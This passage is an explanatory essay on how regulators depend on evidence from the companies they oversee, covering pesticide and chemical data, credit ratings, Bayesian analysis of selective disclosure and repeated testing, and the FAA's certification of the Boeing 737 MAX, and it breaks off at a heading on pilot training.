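# Regulators that rely on regulated industries for safety and risk evidence: aircraft certification, credit ratings, toxicity data and AI

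## Why do regulators let companies supply the evidence on their own risks?

Government regulators produce little of the evidence they use to judge products. For aircraft, medicines, pesticides and bonds, most of it comes from an interested party, meaning a person or company that stands to gain or lose from what the evidence shows. This is usually the maker or seller, who runs the tests, pays someone else to run them, or chooses which results to hand over. AI companies now supply much of the analysis of AI harms in a similar way.

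Some agencies do test for themselves. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), crashes new cars and publishes star ratings for buyers. In its frontal test, a car carrying two belted dummies hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph. NHTSA picked 38 models to rate for the 2026 model year. A separate NHTSA office checks whether cars meet the legal safety standards. According to *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA's 2013 account of that office's work, its staff buy cars from ordinary dealerships, to get what a customer would get, and pay independent laboratories to test them.

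A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the product, used as the label directs, will not cause unreasonable harm to people or the environment. The company submits studies as evidence, and the EPA usually does not run animal tests itself. The EPA explains that its reviewers evaluate the studies one by one. They check the methods, go through the raw data, read the published literature and sometimes ask for more information.

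The contrast is weaker than it looks, because NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the agency spot-checks some models for compliance. For models it does not test, NHTSA also relies on the manufacturer's certification.

### Reasons for the reliance

Regulators rely on companies for evidence because the maker knows the product best. Its chemists or engineers have worked on it for years, while a government reviewer starts with almost no knowledge of it. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) examines how officials get this knowledge from firms. It opens with a line from a 1950 US Supreme Court decision about the power to get information from those "who best can give it and who are most interested in not doing so". The paper points out that no industry gains by sharing facts that will lead to costly rules.

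Another reason is the cost of testing. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2017), a reply to a petition against the weedkiller glyphosate, puts the cost of a single study at several thousand to several million euros, and one dossier can hold several hundred studies. James Bus, a toxicologist who spent much of his career in a Dow Chemical laboratory, says in The Western Producer's *Regulatory bodies insist corporate research OK* (2015) that a pesticide requires well over 100 tests, which cost about $10 million and take several years. Governments do fund some toxicology themselves. The Commission cites the US National Toxicology Program as an example, but says it can cover only a limited number of chemicals.

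In many fields the law also makes the company prove that its product is safe, rather than making the regulator prove that it is dangerous. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), on safety assessment in the food chain, justifies this on the grounds that a company will produce the studies if it has to prove safety before it can sell, and that people and animals would have less protection if the authorities had to prove harm before they could impose a ban.

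In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act long made EPA responsible for obtaining data on chemicals already in use, and the results are good evidence for the European view. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2006) that EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979. GAO noted in 2009 that EPA had to demonstrate certain risks before it could order further tests. That requirement was part of the problem, because a regulator normally needs tests to demonstrate a risk.

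Congress has since amended the Act so that a company may make a new chemical only after it has submitted information and EPA has made an affirmative finding on the risk. The amendment did not give EPA more staff, and the agency is in no position to run the experiments itself because it already struggles to review companies' files on time. GAO found that EPA typically met the law's 90-day deadline in fewer than 10 percent of the new-chemical reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. EPA received more than 2,600 notices of new chemicals in a single recent fiscal year, according to GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* (2025).

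Trade secrets help explain why hardly anyone outside the regulator reads a company's file, but they explain less about why the regulator reads it. EU law now requires officials to publish most of the data behind an application, but applicants can still withhold information such as the manufacturing process if disclosing it would do significant commercial harm. Bus gives another commercial reason for secrecy, which is that once a patent has expired, a rival could use published studies that cost millions to register a competing product. Outside scientists who want to redo a company's analysis may therefore lack the material they need.

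Agencies recruit toxicologists and engineers from the same pool as the firms they oversee and generally cannot match the firms' pay, though the effect of this is harder to document. The closest evidence from Europe is indirect. A 2018 review found that fewer scientists were applying to sit on the panels of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides, and the European Union called in the 2019 regulation for these experts to be properly compensated financially. Low pay may have been only part of the reason applications fell.

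### Three forms of reliance

Under delegated certification, a regulator authorises a company's employees to determine whether its products meet the rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Boeing employees acting under ODA made many of the compliance findings for the 737 MAX, an airliner whose MCAS flight control software pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes.

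A purchased judgement is an outside opinion that the interested party pays for. Before the financial crisis of 2008, bond sellers paid credit rating agencies to grade their bonds, and regulators built those grades into their own rules. *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* (Lynch, 2009) argues that the agencies' profits depended on attracting sellers who would always want the highest grade.

When a regulator relies on submitted data, the company supplies the studies and the regulator draws the conclusion. A chemical company, called the sponsor, commissions and pays for a study of its own product and sends the results to an agency such as the EPA.

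These arrangements differ greatly in what the regulator can check. An EPA reviewer with the raw data can redo the statistics, but a banking supervisor with only a letter grade can't check the analysis behind it. The FAA can review a delegated finding if it has the staff and knows which findings need review.

### How the evidence can mislead

Lying is only one of the ways in which an interested party's evidence can lead an overseer astray.

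- Fabrication is the crudest: a laboratory technician writes down body weights for rats that nobody weighed.
- With a favourable test design, every number is true and the test is too easy. NHTSA warns carmakers that its published laboratory procedures may be milder than the legal standard, so a manufacturer that tests only to those procedures could pass them all and still sell a car that falls short.
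- Selective disclosure means submitting favourable evidence and holding back the rest. A company runs five studies and sends in the three that came out well. To make this harder, the European Union now requires both the company and the laboratory to notify EFSA of each study they undertake for an application, so that the authority knows how many to expect.
- Some tests never take place. Companies had no general duty to test a new industrial chemical before EPA reviewed it, GAO reported in 2005, and mostly they did not. EPA estimated toxicity with models that compared the newcomer with chemicals of similar structure.
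- Some findings never reach the overseer. In December 2006 a manager at a credit rating agency, writing to a colleague about the market their industry had helped to build, hoped they would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The email, which Lynch quotes, became public in 2008, when federal investigators published it. It recorded an opinion rather than a test result, but anyone relying on the ratings would have wanted to know of it.

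The usual safeguards work best against fabrication. Under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules on records, procedures and inspection, an inspector can compare a finished report with the notebooks behind it, which tends to expose invented numbers. But this comparison reveals nothing about a study that the sponsor ran at another laboratory and did not report. Good records also do not make an easy test harder to pass. How much a regulator should discount a favourable file for possible unreported studies or easy tests depends on what it knows about the studies missing from the file.

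### The case for reliance

Defenders of the practice first argue that it is fair. The toxicologist Keith Solomon says in The Western Producer that companies, not taxpayers, should pay for the tests because companies make the profits. The European Commission likewise holds that public money should not buy studies that will help a business put its product on the market. The same idea underlies making polluters pay. If the state ran the tests, it would be covering one of the industry's ordinary costs.

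They also deny that paying for a test means controlling it. Regulators decide which tests a pesticide needs, and Bus insists that industry has no choice in the matter. This is a little overstated, because the European Union lets the applicant design the individual studies. The defence is stronger on the quality of the records. A GLP study reports the data for each animal and often runs to several hundred pages. Bus recalls unannounced inspections at which EPA officials picked a study at random and asked for its records. In Europe, a laboratory caught manipulating results loses its certification and therefore its business. University laboratories generally work outside GLP because of the expense. Bus has an obvious stake in this argument, but EPA makes the compatible point that many published studies lack the detail a reviewer needs to judge the quality of their data, so the company's study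 may well be the one that an official can check most thoroughly.

Coglianese and colleagues argue that informal contacts between regulators and companies, which reformers have long distrusted, help officials learn things that no company would say in public for fear of retaliation from its competitors.

Critics such as Jennifer Sass of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, remain unpersuaded, and Sass calls the industry's safety data biased. The argument about taxpayers is also weaker than its users suppose, because companies can pay for studies that someone else commissions. The glyphosate petition, with 1,070,865 verified signatures, asked that public authorities commission the studies. In PAN Europe's *Commission rejects demands of #StopGlyphosate citizens' initiative*, the campaigners complained that the European Commission had turned down a scheme in which industry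 would still have paid. The Commission had considered that scheme, and its objection was about logistics rather than public money. With so many studies to arrange, it wrote, the task "may prove to be challenging". The number of studies makes that a real worry, but it is much weaker than an objection of principle. The 2019 regulation made a narrow exception, which lets the Commission order verification studies from the EU budget where a case of great public importance has produced serious controversy or conflicting results.

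### Dependence and capture

People who distrust these arrangements often call them regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define the term as a process, or its result, in which regulation repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To establish capture, a critic has to define the public interest in a way that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry sought the move and caused an appreciable part of it. A rule that suits an industry is weak evidence of capture, since an official's mistake or a coincidence can have the same effect.

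Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily. Their example is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advising a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission would in time come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, but scholars have cited it ever since as proof that they did.

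A regulator can depend heavily on a company's data without being captured. An EPA reviewer might receive a complete and honest file from the company, check it against the published literature and refuse the application if the data fall short. Capture is harder to judge when well-meaning officials hear mostly from one side. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, argues that firms can so dominate the information reaching an agency that its staff adopt the industry's preferred policies while sincerely trying to protect the public. Shapiro would presume capture whenever an agency consistently chooses what the industry favours, unless the agency could show otherwise. Carpenter and Moss would first want evidence of what the industry did.

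Carpenter and Moss's test is more useful for disputes about evidence, because an investigator applying it looks for conduct, such as a study withheld or a test condition that a company lobbied to soften. Their definition, as worded, could also cover a company that repeatedly deceives an honest regulator. They accept that some real capture will go undiagnosed under this test for lack of proof of intent. They also argue that proven capture is not always a reason to reject the regulation. In what they call weak capture, industry influence reduces the public benefit of regulation, but people are still better off than they would be without it.

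## How much should a favourable report from an interested party count?

A favourable report should reassure a regulator only to the extent that a dangerous product would have been unlikely to get the same report. The regulator can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much reassurance the report justifies.

In an invented example, 10% of the products that come before a regulator are dangerous, so 1,000 products include 100 dangerous ones and 900 safe ones. A sound tester passes 95% of the safe products and 10% of the dangerous ones, which makes 855 safe passes and 10 dangerous ones. A pass from this tester therefore lowers the probability that a product is dangerous from 10% to about 1.2% (10 out of 865). A lenient tester passes 99% of the safe products and 60% of the dangerous ones, which makes 891 safe passes and 60 dangerous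 ones. A pass from this tester lowers the probability only to about 6.3% (60 out of 951).

The two certificates could look identical, and both testers could have told the truth. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after a pass are the starting odds, here 1 to 9, multiplied by the pass rate of dangerous products divided by the pass rate of safe ones. The ratio of pass rates is about 0.11 for the sound tester and 0.61 for the lenient one, and at a ratio of 1 a pass would give no information about the danger.

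Unlike a pass, a failure should carry more weight with a regulator when it comes from a company's own lenient laboratory than when it comes from a stricter one. The sound tester fails 90 dangerous products and 45 safe ones, so a product it fails has a 67% chance of being dangerous. The lenient tester fails only 40 dangerous products and 9 safe ones, which raises the chance to 82%.

### Repeating a sound test until it passes

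A company can get much of the benefit of a lenient test by repeating a sound one. Suppose it runs the sound test up to three times, stops at the first pass and submits only that result. The file would contain nothing false. If a dangerous product has a 10% chance of passing each run, its chance of obtaining a pass is 27% with up to three runs (1 − 0.9³) and 41% with up to five. Safe products nearly always pass eventually, so the extra passes go disproportionately to dangerous ones.

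| What the company does | Safe products with a pass (of 900) | Dangerous products with a pass (of 100) | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound test, once | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Sound test, up to 3 times | 900 | 27 | 2.9% |
| Sound test, up to 5 times | 900 | 41 | 4.4% |
| Sound test, up to 10 times | 900 | 65 | 6.7% |
| Lenient test, once | 891 | 60 | 6.3% |

With ten attempts the sound test is slightly less informative than the lenient one.

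This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that a dangerous product that has failed once is no more likely to fail the next time than any other dangerous product. That assumption is often wrong. If a chemical reliably causes tumours in a particular strain of rat, repeating the same study does not help the company, and the risk after a pass stays at 1.2%. Independence is a better approximation where a result depends on luck, such as which few animals in a small group fall ill, or where the company changes the strain or the laboratory between attempts.

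Two failures followed by a pass are about 34 times as likely with a dangerous product as with a safe one. A regulator who saw all three results would put the chance that the product is dangerous at 79%, while one who saw only the pass, and believed that the company ran one test, would put it at 1.2%.

### Why companies might disclose the failures anyway

Two economists argued in 1981 that hiding bad results should not work. One of them, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller can say nothing, or something vague like "at least three", but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to a guarantee. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives the seller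 with 99 a reason to speak, and so on down. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends with buyers treating an unlabelled box as empty.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for what he calls persuasion games, one example of which is a regulated firm facing a regulator. The decision-maker adopts "a strategy of extreme skepticism" towards any missing information, and the firm's best response is to disclose everything. In the invented case, if the regulator knows that every company has run the sound test once, a company that submits nothing must have failed it. The regulator will therefore put the chance of danger at 67% whether or not the company reports the failure. On this view, if lying is already illegal, a separate duty to disclose adds little.

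The argument works only if the regulator can verify what the company discloses and knows what evidence the company has. Milgrom acknowledges the second condition. In his model, the buyer can in effect check the claim "I have reported everything I know". He mentions but does not pursue the case in which nobody can verify how many pieces of data the seller holds.

Regulators are usually much closer to that unexplored case. Gao (2022) observes in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* that it is easier to check that submitted data are real than to check that they are complete.

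### When silence may be innocent

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when publishing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings. Dye, and later Jung and Kwon (1988) in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, argued that managers disclose news that is good enough and can withhold the rest because an outsider can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

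Companies that withhold failed results can be much harder to identify when other companies haven't run the test. Suppose that only half of the companies in the invented case have run the sound test, and that the regulator can't tell which. Of 1,000 products, 500 went untested, and 50 of these are dangerous. Among the 500 tested products, 45 dangerous ones and about 22 safe ones failed. If every company with a failed product says nothing, the regulator faces about 567 silent companies, 95 of them with dangerous products. A silent company's product therefore has about a 17% chance of being dangerous, compared with 67% when every company had tested.

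Jung and Kwon also point out that if outsiders learn bad news on their own and the manager then produces information showing that things are less bad than they feared, the manager must have been withholding it. Regulators might watch for reassuring studies that appear only after a scandal.

Uncertainty about the amount of evidence hurts honest companies too. Suppose half of all companies run the sound test once and the other half run it up to three times. A regulator who can't tell them apart should put the risk after any pass at about 2.1%. That overstates the true risk for companies that tested once (1.2%) and understates it for the others (2.9%). Gao finds the same pattern in a model with very large datasets. Companies with good products or little data disclose everything and are still distrusted, while companies with poor products and plenty of data gain by dropping observations until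 the rest looks like data from a better product. The problem fades as the regulator becomes more certain how much data each company started with.

Milgrom solved a related case in which the decision-maker has time to examine only a few of a known number of items. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and the decision-maker assumes that the others are no better than the worst item shown. This is a sensible way to read selected evidence, but it depends on knowing how many items there are.

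### Tests that companies would rather not run

A company may also avoid bad results by not testing. Whether it benefits from this depends heavily on what happens to an untested product. If the company may go on selling until someone proves harm, it has little to gain from testing. In the invented case, the sound test fails 135 of the 1,000 products, so the company would run a 13.5% risk of a damaging result to get permission it already has. If the company can't sell without a pass, the same test gives it an 86.5% chance of the result it needs.

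Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that environmental law has mostly left companies in the first position, because it fails to require them to assess the harm they may be doing and penalises those that do with more regulation. This fits the GAO's finding that makers of new industrial chemicals mostly did not test them when they had no general duty to. In a passage of the article's abstract reproduced in the Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, Wagner adds that when the stakes are high, companies also invest in discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

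Economic theory can also predict too much testing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that when disclosure is voluntary, people investigate more than is good for society. A seller who can hide a bad result and advertise a good one has little to lose by investigating. Shavell concludes that sellers should have to disclose what they find. This account probably differs from Wagner's because in Wagner's setting knowledge of harm brings regulation, so a company can lose by having investigated.

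So a duty to disclose every result, without any duty to test, may lead some companies not to test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, argue that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome if owners know more than the other side even before they investigate, as manufacturers generally do. Voluntary disclosure is then sometimes more efficient.

Heavier penalties may not fix this either. In the model in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), a seller discloses less often as either the damages for withholding information or the chance of being caught increases. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. Fines paid to the government don't compensate buyers, so it is unclear how far this result applies to regulators.

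### Who decides when testing stops

Even a company that hides nothing can influence the outcome by choosing when to stop its research. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this with drug approval in mind. In the model, a company pays for research, and everyone sees the results as they arrive. The company profits from approval whether or not the drug is good, while the regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one. Each new result raises or lowers their shared estimate of the probability that the drug is good.

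The regulator has a break-even point, at which approving and refusing are equally attractive. If *q* is the probability that the product is good, the break-even point satisfies

*q* × (gain from approving a good product) = (1 − *q*) × (loss from approving a bad one).

If the regulator in the invented case gains 1 for each safe product it approves and loses 19 for each dangerous one, it breaks even at *q* = 95%. It will therefore accept up to a 5% chance that a product it approves is dangerous.

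Henry and Ottaviani first let the company make a single, take-it-or-leave-it request. The company tests until the estimated probability that a product is safe reaches 95%, then stops because more research could only put the approval at risk. If research were free and instant, it would give up only on products that were certainly dangerous. All 900 safe products would then win approval, and so would about 47 of the 100 dangerous ones, whose results happened to look good enough at some point. The regulator gains 900 from the safe products and loses 47.4 × 19, also 900, from the dangerous ones. It therefore does no better than if it had refused every application unread, even though the evidence was honest and it drew the right conclusion each time.

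In the second arrangement, the regulator can ask the company for more evidence. Because the company pays for the research, the regulator requires more than 95%. If research were free and instant, the regulator would learn the truth about every product and collect the full 900. But when research costs money, a higher threshold makes companies give up sooner, and they abandon some good products along with the bad.

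The third arrangement deals with part of that problem. The regulator commits in advance to a bar lower than it would otherwise insist on but still above break-even, so companies keep testing for longer. Both sides do at least as well as under the second arrangement. Henry and Ottaviani see the three stages in American history. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association screened drugs using whatever evidence suppliers presented and could not ask for more. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which followed about 106 deaths from a toxic medicine, set up formal approval, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gradually gained the power to demand further evidence. Amendments in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, let the FDA set standards before trials began.

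Their most surprising result, which favours the companies, is that society does best under the first arrangement when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough. This is because a strict regulator ignores what testing costs the company and what approval is worth to it. This is a more serious defence of relying on companies than the usual appeal to expertise, but it counts the company's profit in full alongside the public's gains and losses. Someone who cared only about the public would have no reason to choose an arrangement in which the regulator gets nothing out of the research.

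### What to ask besides the result

Henry and Ottaviani assume truthful reporting. They note that their conclusions would still hold if the company saw the results in private and chose what to disclose, provided that the regulator could observe how long the research had lasted. A regulator that can't observe this can't tell a short, lucky programme from a long one whose unfavourable results have been left out.

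Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, examine what happens when the regulator lacks this kind of knowledge. In their model, a company runs one public test and may then run others in private, disclosing only the results it likes. If the regulator knows the maximum number of private tests, the company can prove it is hiding nothing by running that many uninformative tests and publishing them all. If the regulator is unsure of the maximum, the company can't prove this, and can itself be worse off because the regulator still suspects it of hiding results. Companies with good products therefore have their own reason to want a reliable count of tests.

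The same paper suggests when a favourable report deserves suspicion. In its example, the decision-maker has three possible responses, which might stand for refusal, restricted approval and full approval. The response changes when the probability that the product is good passes one third and again at two thirds. At a probability of one half, the company has a strong incentive to run a conclusive test in private and publish the result only if it is favourable. At three quarters, it already has full approval and would gain nothing from another test.

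A register of tests can show how many there were without showing their results. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre of 4,209 clinical trials whose results were legally due to the FDA. Only about 41% met the one-year deadline.

The regulator also needs to know who chose the test. A regulator that tolerates a 5% risk would refuse a product that had passed only the lenient test if it knew the test was lenient, because a pass still leaves a 6.3% risk. The company benefits from the lenient test only while the regulator mistakes it for the sound one. People may not correct for this well even when they know the other side is selecting the evidence. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment, some participants played researchers who could manipulate which subjects entered a study, and others played evaluators who decided on approval. The researchers behaved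 much as theory predicted and always benefited from being able to manipulate, but the evaluators departed significantly from the predictions.

Finally, the regulator should ask what the company did after a failure. If it ran the test again on the same product, two failures and a pass leave a 79% chance that the product is dangerous. If it found the fault and redesigned the product, the pass is for a different product and the earlier failures count for much less. The list of results would be the same in both cases, so the regulator has to see what changed between the tests.

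## How did the 737 MAX pass certification with a dangerous flight control system?

In March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, Boeing greatly increased the power of MCAS, the software involved in both of the aircraft's crashes. Boeing did not redo its failure analysis after the change, and the FAA engineers and training specialists who most needed to know about the change were unaware of it. The FAA therefore approved the aircraft based partly on an analysis done before MCAS was changed.

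The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Its tone is accusatory, but the staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and quote Boeing's own emails and minutes. Auditors at the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Both accounts can be right, because the process did not require Boeing to hand over some of the most important evidence.

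### Delegation, step by step

An airliner can't enter service in the United States until the FAA issues a type certificate, which is a finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended certificate instead of starting again. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Boeing applied for the MAX's amended certificate in January 2012, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), and received it on 8 March 2017.

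The work in between goes roughly like this:

1. The company and the FAA agree which rules the aircraft must meet.
2. The company writes certification plans. Each plan covers one area of the design and lists the tests and analyses that will show compliance.
3. The FAA decides which plans its own engineers will handle and which it will delegate to the company.
4. The company runs the tests and writes the analyses.
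5. An FAA engineer, or a company employee acting for the FAA, compares the results with the rules and makes a finding of compliance.
6. The FAA issues the certificate.

The delegation in the third step takes place under the ODA programme, which the FAA created by a rule in 2005. Under an older arrangement, the agency appointed individual engineers inside companies, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. Under ODA, it authorises the company as a whole, and the company selects and manages the authorized representatives who make the findings. A representative acts for the FAA when judging a design, but is still paid by the company and answers to its managers.

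The FAA keeps some decisions for itself. It issues the certificate and decides whether to excuse a company from a rule. It let Boeing build the MAX without a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several simultaneous warnings to deal with first, after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and too expensive. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much training pilots need. The agency can also keep any individual compliance finding, and should keep those that involve new or safety-critical features, but it relies largely on the company to learn which features are new or critical.

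The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. The inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in 2013, about a third, and 79 of 91, or 87%, by November 2016, four months before approval. Some papers on AI repeat a less precise claim that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. The inspector general's figures are better, but they are still a poor measure of how much of the risk Boeing was judging, because a plan for cabin fittings would count the same as a plan for flight controls.

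### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and placed them differently on the wing. This made the aircraft less stable at a high angle of attack, meaning a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the angle was high, the flight control system, MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots.

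The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one of them. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could bring the nose back up, but MCAS could then push it down again while the false reading continued. The pilots could prevent this by flipping two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser's motor.

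Boeing originally intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and limited it to moving the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign to help the MAX meet the FAA's requirements on how an aircraft handles near a stall. The new version could act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to about 2.5 degrees. An airliner flies relatively slowly just after take-off, when it is close to the ground and the crew has little time to recover from a mistake.

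### A safety assessment that depended on quick pilots

Manufacturers rate each possible failure by its consequences. In the FAA's scheme, a "major" failure reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's work, a "hazardous" one does so severely and may kill a few people, and a "catastrophic" one would normally destroy the aircraft. Failures with worse ratings must be rarer, and the rules forbid any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. According to an inspector general's review reported by the aviation news service AIN (2020), Boeing's engineers let the system depend on one sensor because the company's analysis did not treat the risk as catastrophic.

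The rating depended on how fast pilots would react. Boeing expected a crew to notice the nose going down and correct it, and the FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond to such a failure within four seconds. A false activation was manageable if the pilots responded promptly, but Boeing concluded in its own hazard assessments that it could be catastrophic if they took more than ten seconds.

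Four seconds was optimistic for a crew that had never heard of MCAS. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also sets off other warnings, so the pilots would have to sort through several apparent problems while the stabiliser was moving. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, later made recommendations about certification assumptions and how crews respond to multiple alerts (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

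Pilots' reaction times were still disputed after the crashes. The FAA tested them in a simulator before letting the MAX fly again, and Senate Commerce Committee staff said Boeing inappropriately influenced the tests.

### Boeing's own errors

After the 2016 redesign, Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS or analyse what would happen if one or more components failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who had approved the change. He later told the House committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

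Some of those engineers had noticed the problems. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a representative raised concerns about false sensor readings after a test flight in which MCAS had counteracted the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser. Colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted those concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but conceded that a pilot who kept struggling against the system could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. The pilots on both flights that later crashed faced that situation.

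The finished system also broke Boeing's own design requirements, one of which was that MCAS should not interfere with recovery from a dive.

Honesty towards the FAA would not by itself have corrected these mistakes, because Boeing had never done the new failure analysis and Teal did not know everything he would have needed to disclose. But if an FAA engineer had known that MCAS had become more powerful, they could have asked to see the new analysis and would then have learned that it didn't exist.

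### Evidence that did not reach the FAA

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". Between 2015 and 2018 Boeing recorded the test result in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS requirements. The House committee's staff found no evidence that anyone shared this result with the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of giving the FAA any of these documents, and said it was not obliged to. The staff called the omission inexcusable but agreed that the rules did not require disclosure.

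One pilot's slow response is weak evidence about the average crew. It is much stronger evidence against the assumption that crews will reliably respond within four seconds, because a test pilot in a simulator probably has an easier time than an airline crew on a routine flight. Boeing also had a reason to repeat the test when it strengthened MCAS more than three years later. The FAA could not infer from Boeing's silence that the result was unfavourable, as the economist Paul Milgrom's sceptical decision-maker would, because it did not know that there was a result.

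Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA would examine MCAS. In June 2013 its employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing feature that also adjusts the stabiliser automatically. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan. Although the description may have been defensible on engineering grounds, the minutes are the strongest evidence that Boeing employees deliberately tried to reduce scrutiny of MCAS. They date from well before anyone proposed the more powerful version.

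The FAA bears more of the blame for missing the 2016 redesign. Boeing submitted no documents to the agency about the change, but the FAA's flight-test staff knew of it. Key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the Department of Transportation's inspector general that they did not know, AIN reported. Someone inside the agency could have told them. The formal safety assessments of MCAS reached the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process and shortly before approval. FAA managers said this timing was not unusual. The inspector general's auditors found that the FAA did not fully understand the assessments until after the first crash.

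A missing cockpit alert had nothing to do with how the MAX won approval, although accounts of the certification sometimes include it. The alert, called AOA Disagree, should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. A software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which left it inoperable on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing missed the error when it tested the software in July 2015, and apparently still did not know of it when the FAA, also unaware, approved the aircraft in March 2017.

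In August 2017, Boeing noticed that an alert on the 737 MAX did not work. It did not tell the FAA or its customers. It planned to fix the software in 2020, when it launched a later model, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time one of Lion Air's aircraft crashed in October 2018, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft without a functioning alert.

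The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, later explained that safety regulations had not required the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, Boeing had to install a working one on every MAX. The alert would not have told pilots about MCAS, but it might have pointed them or a mechanic to the faulty sensor.

### What authorized representatives did not report

The House committee's staff documented four instances in the MAX programme in which they believed authorized representatives had failed to represent the FAA's interests. In one, the representative agreed in 2013 to play down MCAS as a new function. At least four representatives knew about the slow simulator response and did not report it. The representative who raised concerns in 2016 did so with Boeing colleagues but not with the FAA, and the representative who knew about the missing alert did not inform the agency either.

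The staff acknowledged that not all of this violated FAA rules or guidance. A representative's formal task was to decide whether a design complied with the rules, and a representative could do that correctly without reporting a danger that no rule covered. The FAA therefore had people acting on its behalf who saw the evidence, but it did not require them to pass on everything important they saw.

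Some representatives may also have been afraid to speak up. Boeing surveyed them in 2016, when work on certifying the MAX was most intense. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee.

The survey measured perceptions and did not connect the pressure to MCAS or to any particular decision. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But Boeing conducted the survey itself, and a company has little reason to exaggerate findings like these. The findings also fit the inspector general's later conclusion that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its staff were adequately independent.

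### Pilot training and the missing pages

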